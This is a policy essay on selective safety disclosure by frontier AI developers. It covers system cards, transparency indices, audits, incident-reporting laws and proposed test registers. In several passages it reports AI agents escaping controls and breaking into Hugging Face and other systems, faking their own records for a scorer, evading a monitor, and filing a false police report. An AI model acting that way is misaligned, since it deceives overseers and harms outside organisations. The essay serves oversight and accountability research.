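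The typical company in the 2016 study had a slightly negative score, which means that by the study's own measure it did not disclose selectively. It would be odd to borrow the study's method and then assume that AI developers behave worse than the companies it was designed for. System cards also contain a lot of unflattering material, such as the rate at which Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 evaded its monitor.

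Developers may be more open about catastrophes that have not happened than about effects their products already have. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023, scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 questions about what they make public. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), found that companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people used their models and with what effects. Whether readers consider this selective may depend on whether they care more about catastrophe or present harms. Zhu's figures make selective disclosure likely for some developers, but nobody has measured it across the industry.

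### Can outsiders detect it?

A missing document is the easiest omission to detect. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other developers had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google said the release was experimental and a card would follow. It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April.

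In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The complaint required no inside information, because the dates were public. The two sides disagreed about what the promise required, including whether an experimental version that anyone could use counted as a release.

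Critics who suspect that a published card omits a test are in a much weaker position, and usually need someone with legal power to demand documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has that power. It took early steps in an investigation of AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The investigation became public on 30 September. A senior FTC official told Reuters that it covered the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

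On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Investigators could use the documents to compare what a company told the public with its own records, as Robert Bilott did with DuPont's files.

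The FTC's reach has limits, however, because its concern is harm to consumers. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, an omission is deceptive only if it would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A false impression that a chatbot is safe for children would easily meet that test, but a system card that plays down the chance that a model will sabotage its developer's research might not, because hardly any consumer chooses a chatbot on that basis. The public may also never see the documents if the agency closes the case without taking action.

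### What does exposure cost?

The British letter carried no penalty. Government investigations are a more serious threat, and they multiplied in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October, the day Anthropic presented its plan to sell shares to the public, the FTC demanded that the company's executives testify. In the filing for that sale, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony.

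A lawsuit against OpenAI deals more directly with a safety claim. On 14 October a group of US states sued the company under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If the states win, a developer will have been penalized for making its product sound safer than it was, which is the kind of penalty that the argument from greenwashing depends on.

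In Europe, the European Commission is planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources. The Commission itself confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. Under the European Union's AI Act it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. That sounds severe, but the chance of being caught reduces it. If a developer expects a 10 percent chance of exposure, the largest fine costs it on average:

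**0.10 × 3 percent = 0.3 percent of yearly sales**

This is about one day's sales. Even if the fine were certain, it would equal only 11 days' sales. A developer that could release a profitable model a few weeks earlier by leaving out a bad result might accept that risk. The calculation excludes damage to reputation and orders to change a product, either of which could cost more than the fine.

Public opinion might add to the cost. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can hold these views and keep using a chatbot, just as drivers who care about clean air may keep driving.

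The investigations also mostly followed incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' systems. A developer can conclude from them that it should prevent break-ins without concluding that it should publish its worst test results. The case that being caught harms a developer is therefore stronger for accidents and false claims than for omissions.

### Do developers who expect exposure report more?

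*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether findings about scrutiny apply to AI developers, because its researchers questioned companies about their disclosures and then published the companies' scores.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score (out of 100) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 |
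| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 14 | 95 |

The rise between the first two editions is evidence that scrutiny can work. For the second, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on their own practices, and the developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions each. But these companies had agreed to take part, and companies that expect to do badly have more reason to refuse.

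The average then fell by 18 points. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test, since the researchers changed many of the questions and scored several companies for the first time. These included DeepSeek and xAI, which tied with the image generator Midjourney for the lowest score. IBM scored 95. Wan and colleagues noticed that the large frontier developers finished in the middle, and suggested that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to lead. If they are right, publicity can get companies to meet a minimum standard of disclosure but does little to encourage more.

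Google's reports got much longer after the criticism. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six pages, while the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026 had 217, by thezvi's count. The British letter may have contributed, but in the meantime the European Union and California had begun to require documentation from frontier developers, and the newer model had more capabilities that needed testing. Nobody can separate these causes for a single company. Length is also a poor measure of candour, since thezvi's main complaint about the long report was that Google chose comparisons that flattered its model.

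Legal scrutiny may make developers say less. The FTC asked for marketing materials because public statements can be evidence of deception, so each safety claim a company publishes is one more that an investigator can check against its files. A cautious lawyer would advise making fewer and vaguer claims. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts the same response from companies that are penalized for half-truths but not for silence.

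The US government has partly closed off that escape for accidents. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a presidential task force that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Curi reports that the task force was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. But the order gives developers no reason to publish a bad test result that never led to an incident.

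### Does scrutiny reach the riskiest developer?

In the 2016 study, scrutiny seemed to restrain the companies that did the most damage. This requires campaigners to know roughly which companies those are. For pollution they do, because a steelworks plainly pollutes more than a bank, and reporters can use public registries to list the plants that appear to pose the greatest cancer risk. No comparable ranking of AI developers exists, so critics mostly rely on what developers publish and on visible failures.

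This can direct criticism at the wrong company. Suppose that one developer publishes 40 test results and that each has a 5 percent chance of containing something a critic would attack. Another publishes only five results, but its models are worse, so each result has a 10 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that a developer attracts at least one attack is:

**40 results: 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87**

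**5 results: 1 − 0.90⁵ = 0.41**

The developer with the safer models is about twice as likely to be criticised. It could more than halve that risk by publishing as little as its rival.

The investigations of 2026 fit this pattern in some respects. Anthropic's three intrusions became public only because it searched its own records and reported them. The European Commission's questions concern those intrusions and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also revealed that one of its models had sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. xAI did not receive the October demands for documents, although its Grok 4.7 did badly in Gray Swan's tests and it has explained none of its framework revisions. Anthropic told investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the demand for its executives' testimony appears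 to confirm this.

There is also a good case that the FTC had reasons other than their disclosures to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. They are the companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems, and both have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. An investigator with no interest in system cards could reasonably start with them. The FTC began its work before either company disclosed an incident. It says that more demands will follow and that people at other AI companies have also received demands to testify. A company selling shares has reasons to present an investigation as unfair. Hugging Face would have made the July attack public even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

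For now, scrutiny seems to follow incidents that somebody has made public. It will reach the riskiest developer if outsiders are affected by that developer's failures and notice them, or if the developer reports them itself. A company with dangerous internal models, poor records and no noticeable victims may escape it. According to Infobae, Ferguson says that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, and that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do. That approach would also act only after the harm had happened.

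### How much can a dozen developers show?

The 2016 study could compare thousands of companies, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers. Suppose that researchers somehow gave 12 of them scores for danger and for selective disclosure, and found a correlation of −0.44, about as strong as the relationship among polluters. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that more dangerous developers disclose less selectively.) To find the uncertainty, statisticians convert the correlation r to another scale, on which the standard error depends only on the number of companies, n:

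**z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)**

For r = −0.44, z is −0.47, and with 12 developers the standard error is 0.33. Converted back to r, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.81 to 0.18, so the data would be compatible with a very strong negative relationship, no relationship, or a weak positive one. If the true correlation were −0.44, a study of 12 developers would have about a 30 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Researchers would need nearly 40 developers to raise that chance to 80 percent.

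The findings about countries are even harder to repeat. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, which differ in their laws, press, markets and languages as well as in the number of campaign groups. If American developers disclosed more fully, researchers could not tell which difference was responsible.

Researchers could learn more by following the same developers over time, for example by comparing each one's system cards from before and after the FTC's demands. But models, laws and competitors also change every few months, so researchers would need a comparison group of developers that the FTC had not investigated, and an industry-wide investigation may leave none.

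### Would fuller reports help?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) doubt that disclosure achieves much even when companies comply. They argue that lawmakers choose disclosure rules because they are cheap and almost nobody objects to them, and that the rules fail because people don't read the documents, don't understand them, or have too many to read. Their examples include loan terms and medical consent forms. They also worry that a disclosure rule can take the place of a rule that would protect people directly.

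Ananny and Crawford (2018) make a related argument about algorithms in *Seeing without knowing*. People can see inside a system without understanding it, and exposure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. A company can also hide something important by publishing a lot of other material around it. For example, few people will find a bad result on page 180 of a 217-page safety report.

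These criticisms apply most strongly to ordinary customers, hardly any of whom read system cards. METR, journalists and bloggers such as thezvi do read them, and can pass on what matters. Similarly, few residents studied polluters' reports in the Toxics Release Inventory, but ProPublica's reporters did. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argue in *Full Disclosure* that publishing information works when it becomes part of the routine decisions of the people who use it and of the companies that must respond. In their well-known example, restaurants know that diners see hygiene grades on the door when choosing where to eat.

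System cards rarely reach people when they are choosing a model. A business comparing two models might use one, but a person worried about a catastrophe can't avoid it by switching chatbots, because it would also affect people who used neither. Disclosure about rare, severe harm therefore depends on someone with authority over the developer, such as a regulator, an insurer or a court, to act on it. So the 2016 findings apply less to AI than to pollution, and each depends on a condition that AI may not meet.

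| Finding | Condition it needs | Does the condition hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that did more damage disclosed less selectively | Critics can tell which companies are most harmful and concentrate on them | Mostly not. Attention follows public incidents and published documents, and nobody has an agreed ranking of danger |
| Environmental groups made a difference only for more damaging companies | Groups can find what those companies left out | Partly. They can spot a missing card and test a released model, but cannot see internal tests |
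| Civil liberties made a difference only for more damaging companies | Critics can speak freely and have something to speak about | Partly. American and European critics can speak freely, but much of the evidence is with staff, whose legal protection varies |
| Companies in more globalised countries disclosed less selectively (a less robust result) | Countries share an expectation of what a company should report | Weakly. Developers made common promises in Seoul, but no list of required evaluations exists |
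| Companies listed on foreign exchanges disclosed less selectively | Enforced rules on financial reporting encourage openness about other subjects | Unknown. Google was already a listed company when it published the Gemini 2.5 card late, and Anthropic has only begun the process |
| In theory, a penalty for half-truths can lead companies to say nothing (Lyon and Maxwell) | Critics punish misleading reports but not silence | Largely yes for internal models and unreported tests, but not for a public model without a card |

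## Audits, compulsory reports and test registers

Other industries have had the same gaps and built institutions to fill them. Auditors look inside companies, laws that require accident reports create a record of harm, and drug regulators keep lists of the tests companies planned. In 2026 governments and AI developers adopted parts of these arrangements. How much they help depends on details such as who chooses the auditor and who reads the report.

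### Auditors whom the plants chose

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, heavily polluting plants must hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment randomly divided 473 plants into 240 that kept the old system and 233 that used the new one. For the 233, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then re-measured a random fifth of these auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

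Engineers also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants broke the limit for particulates, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut such false readings by about 80 percent, which would leave roughly 6 percent. Plants under the reform also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

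The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. The re-measuring probably mattered a good deal, because it gave an auditor who invented numbers a real chance of being caught. If an auditor falsified five readings and engineers checked each with a probability of one in five, the chance that they checked at least one was:

**1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67**

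This worked because a chimney keeps emitting smoke, so an engineer who returned later could measure nearly the same thing as the auditor had, and the regulator could compare the two figures.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar for AI developers. Auditors would check a developer's safety claims against confidential evidence, including training records, the company's internal use of its models and interviews with staff. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, and the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full version.

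The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any important company deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Some of its contributors work for organisations that now sell or donate such assessments, so they have an interest in the idea, though their concern about auditors' independence runs against that interest.

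METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an example of current practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier thought a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

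OpenAI set the period the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR had published its own list of questions for such an investigation the day before the agreement, so readers can see which ones were left out. The team did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies were also out of scope.

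The team had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team noted that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI later supplied an overlapping set of 1,196. To check what was still missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board the agents had used to communicate and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts were missing small parts, so the set captured only a little over 90 percent of that activity.

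Comparing two records of the same events is a clever way to count omissions without a list of what should exist, because the records should match. But OpenAI supplied both records, and METR could not completely rule out that agents had tampered with them.

Nobody could run a check equivalent to the engineers' visits in Gujarat, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer use the model. The transcripts were also so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR warned that these analysis agents made errors, some of which it probably hadn't caught.

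OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR refuses payment, so unlike an auditor in Gujarat it had no fee to lose, but a company could still stop inviting it. Its researchers admitted that they had worried about discouraging other developers from giving outsiders access, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stood by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows that refusing payment does not make an evaluator independent of a company that controls its access.

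### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Negotiations were difficult at first, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish.

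Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

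Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter, and Gujarat's old system is a good reason to agree with them.

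OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research and Transluce, research groups that, like METR, evaluate AI models for safety risks, published their own terms.

| Evaluator | Scope | Publication | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, access like an employee's | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
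| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Narrow scope |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models subvert control | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential material | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is told of the conversation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, on OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce has editorial control, with redactions | No published results on internal-only models |

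METR will also work at OpenAI, examining misbehaviour during the company's largest training run of one kind. OpenAI acknowledged that this work was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an auditor.

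Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

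The limit on Transluce's report matters most for internal-only models, which these evaluators should cover because outsiders can otherwise test only released ones. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but only the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety will receive those findings. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce does promise to publish which access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers would then have a list of the refusals, which system cards don't provide.

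Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This is a sensible rule against gossip, but employees still have to be willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard about the dismissals may hesitate to speak to an evaluator.

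Embedded evaluators supply some of the missing outside measurement, and METR at Anthropic supplies the most. But developers still choose the evaluators, and nobody has announced a system for rechecking a sample of the evaluators' work. Developers could make such a system possible by storing a copy of each model version that an evaluator tested, so that a second evaluator could rerun a fifth of the tests on it. This could catch false test results, but it would do little to check a judgment that catastrophe is unlikely.

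### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before their release, but it relies on developers' agreement rather than legal power. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. OpenAI reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides what is relevant. The British institute can also publish its own accounts, and has done so about an incident in its cyber tests.

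Tests timed to a release come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by contrast, developers gave METR their most capable internal models whether or not they planned to release them, and METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the developers approved.

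### Reports that the law requires

Even an evaluator with perfect access has no record of catastrophes to use in deciding how much weight to give each danger. Laws requiring companies to report accidents could build such a record, at least for smaller failures.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

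The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within a time limit that depends on the harm, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They also send the office a report on each of their riskiest models, which covers how they use the model to develop or test other models.

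| | Reaches the public | Reaches only the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The safety framework, a report with each new model, and an anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027 | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to reduce serious risks | The full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents |

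Most of the useful material is in the right-hand column. The Toxics Release Inventory helps researchers because it names individual plants. Anonymised totals could eventually show whether incidents are becoming more common, but a reader couldn't use them to judge a particular developer.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe of the kind the law describes, and it covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The deception category might apply, because METR found that some agents had faked parts of their own records, thinking a scorer would read them, but a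 lawyer could argue either way about whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A register that uses this definition may exclude the best-known accident of the year, and it will miss most near misses.

The reporting deadline also runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never examines its logs would never miss it. Anthropic left the evidence of its intrusions unread for about three months and then notified the public within a week of finding it, well inside a 15-day limit.

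SB 53 does reach safety claims directly. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and reasonably, and a misleading omission might qualify. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law's fuller duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so for any of them one violation costs at most:

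**$1 million / $500 million = 0.2 percent of yearly revenue**

California has acted against OpenAI, but apparently under older laws. It subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and on 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI tested carelessly, and that this was a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Part of his case concerns safety claims. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had found.

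The suit also shows how little a legal demand may obtain. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He counts at least 80 incidents and says the company has not answered his detailed questions about them. No court has tested these allegations. In DuPont's case, a private lawyer got the company's files through a court order. A court could also order OpenAI to produce more, but this would take time.

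The European Commission had publicly done no more than ask OpenAI and Anthropic questions. Illinois has added an audit requirement that begins in 2028. Evidence from Gujarat suggests checking, once it begins, whether developers choose and pay their own auditors and whether anyone repeats the auditors' measurements.

### Registering a trial before it starts

Medicine also had a problem with omitted results. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the successful ones. Doctors who read every published article would still get the wrong impression, and had no way to know how many trials were missing.

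Before the first patient joins a clinical trial, researchers enter it in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, listing the treatment, the planned number of patients, the main outcome and the expected finishing date. Anyone can then see if that date passes without a result, or if the published article features a different outcome. Since 2005 many leading medical journals have refused to publish trials not registered in advance, and a 2007 US law requires many sponsors to post results within a year of finishing.

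The best evidence of what a list can reveal came from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company seeking FDA approval for a drug must report the trials meant to support its application, including those that failed. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from FDA reviews and looked for each one in the medical journals.

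| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94 percent) looked positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 (51 percent) to be positive. The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

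These figures are enough to work out a version of the greenwashing score. Let each trial be an item and give weight only to the 36 trials that did not succeed, since those are the ones a company might prefer to hide:

**score = 51/74 − 14/36 = 0.69 − 0.39 = 0.30**

That is the same score as the imaginary railway's. If the 11 trials that journals presented as positive count as omissions as well, the score becomes:

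**score = 40/74 − 3/36 = 0.54 − 0.08 = 0.46**

Nobody could have calculated either figure from the journals alone.

Registration alone doesn't make companies publish. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of the trials, including 41 percent on time. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, and the researchers blamed the poor record on weak enforcement. Because the trials were registered, the researchers could still count the roughly 1,500 without results and identify the sponsor of each.

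There is some evidence that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After that, researchers had to register their trials and state the main outcome in advance, and 2 of 25 trials found a significant benefit. Treatments and trial methods changed over the same years, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

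### Registering an evaluation

A test register records, on a certain date, what a company plans to do before it knows the result. Companies don't all have to run the same test, so a register could work for AI evaluations even though they change with every model, just as drug trial registers work for trials that differ from one another.

An entry in a test register might name the training run, the danger, the test, the number of attempts and the score that would change the developer's decision. Anthropic's statement that a model able to replace its researchers should score at least 85 percent on CoBench would fit such an entry well. If the developer replaced a test that had become too easy, it could amend the entry, and the register would show the change and its date.

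The tests could stay secret, so that attackers couldn't use them and developers couldn't train models on them. The developer would run the test's text through a standard program that turns any document into a short code, and publish only the code. Later it would show the text to an evaluator, who would run it through the same program. If the codes matched, the evaluator would know that the developer hadn't altered the test since registering it.

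A harder problem is that a developer can run evaluations with little time or money, and without anyone outside the company knowing. Suppose it tries 20 tests and its model does well on 12. It could then register those 12, run them again and publish every result. The register would show 12 tests planned and 12 reported, with no sign of the 8 bad results. A drug company would struggle to do this, because a trial takes hundreds of patients and often years, and the hospitals would know about it.

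A register would therefore need someone inside the company, perhaps an embedded evaluator, who could look for unregistered runs. METR's planned work at OpenAI includes sampling records of evaluations from the company's largest training run. METR could compare such a sample with a register, much as it matched messages with transcripts in August. With a register, the evaluator would also have something definite to check, instead of relying on the company to point out what was relevant.

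Companies would also have to register tests before they started using a model for their own work, because registering shortly before release would miss whatever happened during training and internal use. Someone would also have to refuse companies that don't register, as medical journals did with unregistered trials. A government that buys AI models or an insurer could do this, but nobody does now.

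A small version of this already exists. Before starting work at OpenAI, Apollo Research published four claims that it will try to confirm or refute:

- Training did not reward models for subverting control.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo has promised two reports that will include the questions it could not assess. In 2027 readers will be able to check the reports against the four claims, as they would check a trial against its entry in a register.

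Apollo and OpenAI chose those claims, however, and a developer filling in a register would choose its own tests. A register of plans would show which promised tests a company had not reported, but not the dangers it had never planned to test for. The FDA decides what evidence a new drug needs, so a drug company can't avoid a question by leaving it out of the plan.

The US government has a framework for evaluating frontier models before release, which might serve that purpose for AI, but the criteria are not public. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued to obtain them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first batch released, 132 pages with almost everything of substance blacked out. The group is continuing its suit. If the framework specifies which dangers a developer must test for, the list that critics lack may already exist, but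 they can't use it to count what a system card leaves out. Similarly, the FDA's files on antidepressants didn't show what the journals had left out until researchers compared the two.
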